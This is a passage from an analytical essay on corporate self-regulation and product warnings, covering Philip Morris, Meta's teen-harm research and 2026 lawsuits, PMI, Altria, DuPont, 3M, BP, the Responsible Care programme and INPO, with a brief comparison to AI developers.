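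By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent is unusually good, because Philip Morris planned for years to get a law it could accept. Showing that the law moved policy away from the public interest is much harder, since the public was probably better off with it than with no law. That would make it weak capture at most. Philip Morris gained a regulatory advantage but did not show restraint. It kept selling Marlboro, and Philip Morris International, the foreign business that Altria spun off in 2008, still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year.

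The campaign also failed to protect the company in court. When the Department of Justice sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for FDA regulation as proof that it had changed. The judge ruled against the company in 2006 and found that the industry was likely to keep deceiving people.

### Facebook's warning about passive use

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gave its clearest warning about its own product in December 2017. In *Hard Questions*, two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), wrote that people who spend a lot of time reading posts without interacting tend to feel worse afterwards. They cited an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students who posted or talked to friends on it (recounted in McIntyre, 2017, *Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?*). But they also wrote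 that exchanging messages and comments with close friends was linked to greater well-being.

The warning followed similar criticism from outsiders. Business Insider's *Facebook admits that social media can be bad for you* noted that a former Facebook executive had recently accused social networks of "destroying how society works". Quartz complained that the company's remedy was "more Facebook". The distinction between reading and interacting had scientific support, but it also suited a company that needs people to post things for others to read.

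Facebook did act on the post in January 2018, when it began ranking posts from friends and family above those from businesses and publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Anyone relying on public statements could reasonably have seen this as a small act of restraint.

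Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 suggest that Facebook changed how it ranked posts at least partly to keep people active. In 2017, its staff had worried that people were commenting and sharing less, and hoped that the new ranking would reverse the decline. Company researchers later warned that the new ranking was rewarding angry posts. Facebook may also have wanted to improve people's well-being, but it might have made the change without that aim.

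### Calls for regulation

In March 2019 Zuckerberg called in the *Washington Post* for new government rules for the internet, covering harmful content, elections, privacy and people's ability to move their data between services. He wrote that lawmakers often told him Facebook had too much power over speech, "and frankly I agree". In 2021 Facebook ran advertisements across the United States calling for updated internet regulations, and pointed out that Congress had last passed comprehensive ones in 1996.

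None of these proposals would have limited how long teenagers could use Facebook's Instagram app or which features it could show them. They mostly concerned decisions for which Facebook had been criticized from all sides, and a law would have let it share the blame. Some critics also suspected that Facebook wanted rules only a large company could afford. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing illegal content. But he added that the standard could be proportionate to a platform's size, a concession that a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would probably oppose.

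### What Meta's researchers had found

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. Researchers at Instagram had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company had not published this finding, and it was telling legislators that research on social media and children's well-being was inconclusive.

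Facebook replied that the newspaper had quoted the research selectively. The figure applied to teenage girls who already had problems with body image, and some of the work drew on only 40 teenagers. The company had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. It said that on 11 of them, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse. This fairly corrects the headline, but surveys that ask people how an app affects them are weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

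A later study, Project Mercury, used a stronger method. In this 2020 experiment, Meta and the research company Nielsen had people stop using Meta's apps, according to school districts' court filings against Meta, made public in November 2025. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. According to the school districts' lawyers, one employee compared keeping quiet about it to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that people may have reported feeling better without Facebook because they expected to.

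The objection has some merit, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so. But students in the experiment cited in the 2017 post also knew whether they were reading or posting. The finding was also not much of a secret. In 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues published a larger experiment in which people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier. Meta later cooperated with academics on an experiment during the 2020 election, which also found small improvements. The case against Meta therefore rests more on its reassuring the public despite its own contrary results than on its hiding a unique discovery.

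The same court papers also describe what Meta expected to lose by making its products safer. The school districts said that Meta had tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts, found that this made users less likely to feel bad about themselves, and dropped the plan because it was "pretty negative" for its business measures. They also said that Meta's growth team calculated in 2020 that making all teenagers' accounts private by default would lose Instagram 1.5 million teenage users a year. Meta made new accounts private for users under 16 in 2021, and extended the setting to existing teenage users in 2024. If the lawyers quoted these papers fairly, Meta had estimated what it would lose from safer designs and for several years chose not to accept the loss.

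### Teen accounts and lobbying

Meta's main answer is that it has added many protections for teenagers. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see. Child safety experts and some former employees have called such features little more than window dressing, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press. One of those former employees, the engineering director Arturo Béjar, helped test 47 of Instagram's safety features in 2025. The testers judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and only 8 worked fully. Meta said the testers' report misrepresented its tools.

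Meta announced Teen Accounts the day before a House committee voted on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate had passed a version 91 to 3 that July. Snap and Microsoft supported the bill, but Meta did not. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying that year, across all subjects. The House did not vote on the bill before the session ended. The timing fits an attempt to forestall regulation, although Meta must have started building the feature months earlier and also faced lawsuits from dozens of states.

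Meta supported some children's safety laws. From 2023 it asked legislators to require app stores to check users' ages and get parents' consent before a child could download an app. Such a law might well protect children, and parents might find it easier to give consent in one place. It would also put much of the work and legal risk on Apple and Google, which run the largest app stores. Meanwhile NetChoice, a trade association that includes Meta, sued to block several state laws that put duties on the platforms themselves, including California's rules on designing services for children.

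### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jurors set damages at $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

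The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million after finding that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. In August the judge ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

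The largest case, which a group of 29 states filed against Meta in 2023, ended before a verdict. Four states began the trial in Oakland in August on behalf of the group. Eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American reported. Spread over ten years, the main settlement would cost Meta at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The judge has approved the main settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

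The new limits may matter more to Meta than the money. By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also hide "like" counts from these users, the change that the school districts said it had tested and dropped. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, and a court order will forbid misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta accepted these terms to end a lawsuit in which, by its own estimate, the penalties could have reached $1.4 trillion, so they do not count as restraint.

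Ortutay and Chan report that about $5.3 billion of the settlement, including Texas's share, depends on Meta's rivals YouTube and TikTok. The states will receive it only if both companies adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay a matching sum. Meta's own daily limit would then also fall to one hour. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

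Meta would have to pay more and accept a stricter limit if this arrangement worked, which counts against reading it as a plan to raise rivals' costs. It resembles Schelling's example of hockey players who would wear helmets if everyone had to. A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok, so a limit on Meta alone would lose Meta users and may not help the teenager much. Meta would therefore want the limit to apply to TikTok whether it was sincere or self-interested.

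### Which companies leave files, and who speaks for them

Philip Morris's and Meta's internal documents became public through lawsuits and leaks, so they can't show the motives of companies that avoided lawsuits by acting early. Research also creates evidence that can be used against the company that did it. Meta's studies of teenagers became exhibits against it, while a competitor that never studied whether its app was harmful would have nothing comparable to hand over. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to do less research into the harm its products cause.

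Settlements can keep evidence from the public as well as release it. Claims Journal (2026) reported that when Meta settled with a school district in May 2026, Zuckerberg and other executives no longer had to testify at a trial due to start in June. The August settlement came before Zuckerberg could testify in the states' case. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC, so more documents may still appear.

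Companies sometimes withhold records from the other side in a lawsuit by claiming attorney-client privilege. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use this privilege to withhold records of its lawyers advising researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said that these were ordinary legal discussions and that it had not deleted any research.

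McDaniel and Malone could search the tobacco archive themselves, and anyone who doubts their reading can check it. Much of what the public knows about Meta's documents, however, comes from passages chosen by a whistleblower, journalists or lawyers trying to win a case. Meta's complaint about selective quotation is therefore plausible in general, and Meta could address it by publishing the full documents. It published two of the slide decks in 2021, with its own notes in the margins.

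In one message quoted by the school districts, a Meta employee joked that Instagram was a drug and that "we're basically pushers". The message is evidence that some staff were uneasy, but people at a company that large disagree with each other, and it doesn't establish what Zuckerberg believed or why the company made any decision. Parrish's 2001 speech deserves more weight because he was a senior vice president explaining Philip Morris's strategy to its board, and the company then spent money on polls, lobbyists and advertisements to carry it out.

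## Sales and investment figures: tobacco, chemicals and oil

Parrish explained in his speech to the board what Philip Morris was trying to achieve. Outsiders can often find out more easily whether a company went on to sell less of a product it had called harmful, because listed companies must publish accounts that can be compared from year to year. But the accounts rarely show why sales fell, and the fall might have happened without any warning or promise.

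### Philip Morris International's smoke-free future

In 2016 Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, committed to a "smoke-free future". It planned to replace cigarettes with products such as IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. In 2020 it set targets for 2025: fewer than 550 billion cigarettes a year, down from 707 billion in 2019, and more than 250 billion units of smoke-free products, up from 60 billion. It later added that these products should bring in more than half its revenue.

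Philip Morris International (PMI) missed all three targets. In 2025 it shipped 607.4 billion cigarettes, 10% more than its limit, and 179.1 billion smoke-free units. Smoke-free products brought in 41.5% of revenue, according to PMI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Cigarettes shipped (billions) | Average yearly change since the previous row | Smoke-free share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
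| 2016 | 812.9 | | 3% |
| 2018 | 740.3 | −4.6% | 14% |
| 2020 | 628.5 | −7.9% | 24% |
| 2022 | 621.9 | −0.5% | 32% |
| 2024 | 616.8 | −0.4% | 39% |
| 2025 | 607.4 | −1.5% | 41.5% |

Between 2020 and 2025 the smoke-free share of revenue rose by more than 17 percentage points, but cigarette shipments fell by only 3.4%. Cigarettes can become a smaller part of a company's business while it sells almost as many of them. In 2024 they made up 79.5% of the units PMI shipped, and in 2025 they made up 77.2%. If PMI had shipped exactly as many cigarettes in 2025 as in 2024, their share would still have fallen to 77.5%:

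616.8 / (616.8 + 179.1) ≈ 77.5%

So growth in the other products accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.3 points. Shares of revenue make the shift look even larger, because PMI earns more from each smoke-free unit. These products were only 23% of the units it shipped in 2025. Some of the growth also came from PMI's 2022 acquisition of Swedish Match, which makes nicotine pouches. PMI's chief executive, Jacek Olczak, described 2025 as the fifth consecutive year of rising total volume, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Travel retail shines for Philip Morris International as smoke-free drive accelerates*.

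The cigarette target may not have required PMI to change anything. *Analysis of Philip Morris International’s ‘aspirational’ target for its 2025 cigarette shipments* (Mehegan, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) fitted three statistical models to the company's quarterly shipments from 2012 to 2019. Extended to 2025, the models predicted between 508 billion and 549 billion cigarettes, all within the target. Models fitted to shipments after 2019 predicted 616 billion to 623 billion, much closer to actual shipments.

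Mehegan and colleagues call the target highly conservative, though their simplest model meets it with fewer than a billion cigarettes to spare. The earlier trend also includes several years in which IQOS was already replacing some of PMI's cigarettes. From 2013 to 2020 PMI's cigarette sales fell by 3.7% a year, against 2.6% for the world market outside China and 1.8% for its largest competitor, British American Tobacco. This is consistent with IQOS having reduced PMI's cigarette sales. But from 2020 to 2022 PMI's sales fell by only 0.8% a year, while British American Tobacco's fell by 3.0%.

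Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*, also argue that the latest results undercut the company's claims. Edwards also worked on the earlier study, so the two are not independent. Edwards and Hoek point out that a foundation PMI set up made phasing out smoked tobacco a core measure of whether tobacco companies were changing.

In the third quarter of 2026, PMI's revenue from cigarettes and other smoked products grew by 6.4%, faster than the 4.1% for smoke-free products, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025) put smoke-free products at 41% of revenue a year earlier, so their share must have slipped slightly. This is only one quarter, though, and underlying smoke-free revenue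 had grown by 13.7% in the first half of 2026, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Travel retail among PMI’s top-performing IQOS markets in Q2*. Higher prices can also increase cigarette revenue while shipments fall.

Philip Morris International (PMI) says it has invested more than $14 billion in smoke-free products since 2008, much more than it would have needed to spend on good publicity. But that averages less than $1 billion a year, and PMI paid its shareholders $4.6 billion in dividends in the first six months of 2026 alone, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

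A smoker who switches completely to IQOS probably breathes in fewer toxic chemicals. In 2020 the FDA allowed PMI to say so, though not to claim that switching reduces the risk of disease. Replacing cigarettes with IQOS may therefore have done some good, but PMI did not hold back its overall sales. It shipped 25% fewer cigarettes in 2025 than in 2016, but only about 4% fewer units of all its products combined.

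### Altria leaves the market and buys Juul

Altria, PMI's former parent, kept the American cigarette business and also sold e-cigarettes. In 2014 its MarkTen e-cigarettes carried a warning of more than 100 words that called nicotine addictive and very toxic, though no federal rule yet required one. It was much longer than the warnings on Altria's cigarettes, and critics suspected that the company wanted to look honest or protect itself from lawsuits. Altria said it was informing its customers. The company launched MarkTen nationwide the same year.

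On 25 October 2018 Altria's chief executive, Howard Willard, told the FDA in a letter that pod e-cigarettes, which use sealed cartridges of nicotine liquid, were contributing significantly to the rise in teenage vaping. He did not think Altria's own pods were a problem, but promised to stop selling them until the FDA authorised them or the youth problem was under control. In early December Altria closed the rest of its e-cigarette business, citing poor financial results. On 20 December it paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul Labs, whose pod device dominated the American market.

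Altria was already negotiating with Juul when it sent the letter, in which it presented itself as giving up a legal product because of its danger to children. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, complained that the purchase contradicted what the company had told him.

In April 2020 the FTC challenged the deal under antitrust law. It alleged that Juul had required Altria to leave the e-cigarette market as a condition of the investment, and that the two competitors had thereby agreed not to compete. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in February 2022. He ruled that the FTC's lawyers had not proved such an agreement and accepted that Altria had its own business reasons for leaving. The lawyers appealed to the FTC's commissioners. In March 2023 Altria gave up its Juul shares, by then worth about $250 million, in exchange for rights to some of Juul's heated-tobacco technology.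 The FTC dropped the case that summer without deciding whether the original deal was illegal.

The judge's reasoning helped Altria in the antitrust case but weakens any claim that it showed restraint, because Altria gave up very little by withdrawing its e-cigarettes if they were failing anyway. It lost 98% of what it paid for Juul only because the investment went badly. In June 2023 it bought NJOY, another maker of pod devices. The FDA had authorised NJOY's main device, so the purchase at least met one of the conditions in Willard's letter.

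### DuPont and CFCs

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible research showed a threat to health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. The promise had no deadline, and DuPont could decide which research was credible.

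For more than a decade, DuPont said the evidence against CFCs was not strong enough. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. DuPont had been looking for substitutes but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration made new rules unlikely. This fits the theory that companies act to forestall regulation.

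Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont publicly backed an international limit and resumed its research. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But on 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

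This decision showed restraint, because the treaty then required only a 50% cut. DuPont could also afford it, since CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell substitutes at several times the price. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company had supported international rules partly because it was likely to profit from them. The treaty also mattered because, if DuPont had stopped alone in 1980, its customers could have bought the same gases from someone else.

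DuPont changed its position within days of the NASA panel's findings, which probably affected the timing. Governments later tightened the treaty into a full ban. DuPont planned to end production for industrial countries by the end of 1994, but the EPA asked it to continue for another year so that people could still service the air conditioners in older cars. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

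### 3M and PFOS

On 16 May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a long-lasting chemical used in firefighting foam, and related compounds used in its Scotchgard fabric protector. This was hardly a warning, because although 3M acknowledged that the chemicals were turning up in people and wildlife around the world, it said the low levels posed no health risk. The EPA was more worried, partly because of animal studies that 3M had given it, and officials said they would have acted if the company had not.

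The products 3M withdrew made up about 2% of its annual sales of nearly $16 billion, or some $320 million, and it did not have replacements ready for all of them. The withdrawal was late, because 3M had known since the 1970s that such chemicals were building up in its workers' blood. It also came under pressure from a regulator, but nine years before an international treaty restricted PFOS.

Other companies replaced some of 3M's output. DuPont, which had been buying a related chemical, PFOA, from 3M to make Teflon, opened its own PFOA plant in North Carolina in 2002. Chinese factories increased their production of PFOS to more than 200 tonnes a year by 2006, according to published estimates. But 3M had been producing over 3,000 tonnes a year of the chemicals that PFOS comes from, so the new producers replaced only a small fraction of that. The average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell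 by more than 85% between 1999 and 2018.

Competitors largely took over from 3M in PFOA, as the familiar excuse for continuing to sell a harmful product predicts, but mostly did not in PFOS. This was partly because the EPA restricted new American uses of PFOS from 2002, which made it harder for other companies to replace 3M.

Even after stopping, 3M remained liable for what it had already sold. In 2023 it agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion to American water suppliers whose water contained PFOS and similar chemicals.

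### BP and three other oil companies

In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that the evidence linking human emissions to climate change was serious enough to act on. No other head of a major oil company had gone so far. BP had recently left an industry group that opposed limits on emissions. In 1998 it promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and in 2002 it announced that it had done so. The promise did not cover emissions from the fuel its customers burned, which make up most of an oil company's total. Meanwhile, BP became a much larger producer by taking over two American rivals, Amoco and Arco.

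Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said, promised and did between 2009 and 2020. They counted 39 climate and energy terms in annual reports, adjusting for length. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. A company got one point for a step towards clean energy, lost one for a step away from it, and got zero if its reports didn't cover the indicator. They also compared the companies' production, reserves, earnings and capital spending.

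BP and Shell came to talk about climate change much more. BP's reports used terms in the climate category 22 times in 2009 and 326 times in 2020. Pledges grew faster than actions at all four companies, and Chevron's and ExxonMobil's scores for action never rose above zero. Between 2010 and late 2018, BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into low-carbon energy, Shell put in 1.3%, and Chevron and ExxonMobil each put in less than 0.25%.

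In some cases, the companies' actions seemed to conflict with their promises. BP pledged in its 2019 report to shift investment away from oil and gas, but that year it gained rights to explore another 58,000 square kilometres. Shell promised not to explore in new areas after 2025, but its undeveloped exploration area grew by about 38,000 square kilometres in 2020. Li and colleagues suspect that Shell was hurrying to explore before the deadline.

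Two weaknesses of Li and colleagues' method are that it relies heavily on what companies chose to report and that it counts some modest steps, such as joining an industry climate group, as actions. But sales or output figures alone can also give the wrong idea of which company showed the most restraint. ExxonMobil said little about moving away from oil, yet it was the only one of the four companies whose output fell steadily, by about 17% between 2011 and 2020. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to the market and not to any climate policy.

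ExxonMobil said in 2020 that production cuts by individual companies "would simply result in production shifting from one producer to another". BP, by contrast, promised that August to cut its oil and gas production by 40% between 2019 and 2030, from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to about 1.5 million. It also planned to raise its annual low-carbon spending from $750 million to $5 billion by 2030. Of the four companies, only BP had promised to shrink its main business.

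In February 2023, after a year of record profits, BP reduced its planned production cut to 25%. In February 2025 it dropped the cut and said it would increase production to between 2.3 million and 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. That range is 4% to 12% below the 2019 level, but about the same as or higher than BP's 2024 production. BP also reduced its planned spending on the energy transition to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year.

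BP's target had a date and a number, so outsiders could see when the company abandoned it. But BP could abandon it without paying a penalty, and its shares rose by about 8% on the day it announced record profits and its first retreat from the target. By 2025 an activist investor, Elliott Management, was pressing BP to improve its returns.

Even if BP had kept to the target, the world might not have burned much less oil, because BP planned to sell some of its fields. In 2020 it completed the sale of its Alaskan business to Hilcorp, a private company that continued to produce oil there. Such a sale reduces the seller's output but does not necessarily reduce total emissions.

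### What the companies that stopped had in common

| Company and product | Share of its revenue | Something to sell instead | Pressure from outside | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs | About 2% | Yes, at higher prices | A treaty requiring cuts of half | Stopped |
| 3M, PFOS | About 2% | For some uses | A regulator prepared to act | Stopped |
| Altria, its own e-cigarettes | Very small | A share of Juul | FDA concern about teenagers | Stopped, then bought into the market leader |
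| PMI, cigarettes | 97% in 2016 | Yes | Taxes and falling demand | Down by a quarter, mostly before 2020 |
| BP, oil and gas | Nearly all | Yes, but less profitable | Climate policy that set no limit on its output | Planned a large cut, then dropped it |

DuPont and 3M, the two companies that clearly showed restraint, gave the weakest warnings. DuPont was still disputing the need for large cuts in March 1988, and 3M denied that there was a health risk. PMI and BP spoke much more openly about the harm their products do, but kept earning most of their income from those products. An AI developer that sells access to its most capable models is closer to PMI and BP in this respect than to DuPont.

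A profitable substitute was not enough to make PMI stop selling cigarettes. It has used cigarette income to pay for the substitute while still trying to lead the cigarette market. Decades of liability have not been enough to make cigarette companies stop either. A binding rule on all producers seems more important, but 3M stopped without one.

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions caused a company to stop. The four conditions (a product that is a small part of the business, a substitute, a binding rule and a threat of liability) can be present or absent in 16 combinations, most of which do not appear here. The conditions also tend to occur together. DuPont had a small product, a substitute and a treaty at the same time, so its decision alone can't show whether two of the three would have been enough.

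There is also a selection effect, because historians have written far more about CFCs than about the many chemicals that companies quietly dropped over poor sales or legal worries. Some of the conditions also influence each other. DuPont resumed its search for substitutes when it expected new rules, and the prospect of substitutes then made it easier for governments to agree on stricter rules.

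## Statistical comparisons: companies that joined safety programmes and companies that did not

With hundreds of companies instead of five, researchers can compare firms of similar size, in the same business and under the same laws, and one unusual chief executive or well-timed patent makes little difference to the result. Nobody has collected hundreds of own-product warnings for such a study. The nearest substitute is membership of a self-regulation programme, in which companies sign up to a code of conduct written by their own industry. Joining is only a proxy for warning the public, because a chemical company that signs a code accepts that its factories need careful management but doesn't have to tell anybody that its products could hurt them.

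Companies also choose whether to join, which creates a selection effect. Suppose most companies that join have old, dirty factories. If such factories are easy to clean up, members will improve faster than other companies even if the programme does nothing. If they are hard to clean up, members will improve more slowly, and the programme will look worse than it is. Industries differ too. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. Comparing members with companies in other industries, such as chemical makers with bakeries, would mostly measure differences between the industries.

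### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

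The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress. The association had expelled no members by the time King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked.

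King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each factory's releases of 246 chemicals, as listed in its mandatory reports, and weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. They then compared each factory's yearly total with what they would expect from a factory of its size and type in that year.

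The 130 companies that belonged to the programme in 1990 tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. Over the whole period the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly reduction grew by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not tell which members were trying.

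This result has two weak points. First, members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. Second, the result was less certain when King and Lenox removed lasting differences between companies, because that test relies on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference could have been due to chance.

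### Correcting for who joined

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, uses instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrumental variable is something that changes a company's chance of joining but has no other effect on the pollution of the factory under study. In the paper's example, Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a factory in New Jersey. This gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care, because it must do some of the work anyway. Its factory in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing factories like the Louisiana one with similar non-members gives a fairer estimate of how membership affects pollution.

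The second instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those early members had presumably joined for its lobbying and publicity. The first instrument fails if Dow's engineers use in Louisiana what they learn in New Jersey, and the second fails if the association had always attracted companies that would find pollution hard to reduce.

In a draft covering 2,735 factories between 1988 and 2001, an ordinary comparison made member factories appear to pollute about 20% more per worker than similar non-members. The correction shrank this gap to between 3% and 5%, which could have been chance. In the version that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, with 3,278 factories, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That would cancel about four years of progress, since the average factory was cutting its pollution by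 4% a year. The estimates are too far apart to show how much harm the programme did, if any, but neither shows that it reduced pollution on average.

The same economists found a better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership made a factory 69.3% less likely to have an accident that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

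This figure is probably too high. Member factories had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 factories against 1.12. The statistical model implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate of non-members. That is a large effect to infer from 304 accidents, and the estimate met only the loosest of the usual standards for ruling out chance. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member factories with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 factories.

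Even the smaller reduction would be worth having, and a programme could plausibly prevent accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that an accident costs the company money, and that managers can prevent many accidents just by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often takes new equipment, and it may save the company nothing if no law limits the chemical. If this explanation is right, members kept the part of their promise that paid for itself, so the fall in accidents is weak evidence of restraint.

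### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years. They found no discernible effect in a sample of 821 factories between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 factories. Studies like these can miss small improvements, especially in rare events such as serious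 accidents.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, rather than measuring its pollution (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Most of what members promised was also already compulsory by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

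The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members had reduced the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017, and the intensity of their greenhouse gas emissions by 14%. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme, which may have improved just as much.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. A panel that President Carter had set up recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities had good reason to watch each other, because another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

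About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching the operators work and looking for problems. INPO then grades the plant. The reports are confidential, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, which is embarrassing for those with the lowest grades.

Some members resisted during the first five years, until a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A plant's grade also affects its insurance premiums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned company that insures the utilities' plants against damage, requires its customers to belong to INPO. Leaving INPO would therefore be expensive. Trout works for a company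 that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in insurance as a form of regulation.

INPO can also turn to the federal regulator, the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its problems had not been fixed. In early 1988 INPO told the utility's board that management was to blame, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

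American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because its safety systems had detected a problem. By 2010 a typical reactor went a year without an automatic shutdown. Plants' output had risen from about 63% of their maximum to more than 91%, and workers were receiving about a sixth as much radiation. These figures measure how smoothly the plants run, and may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

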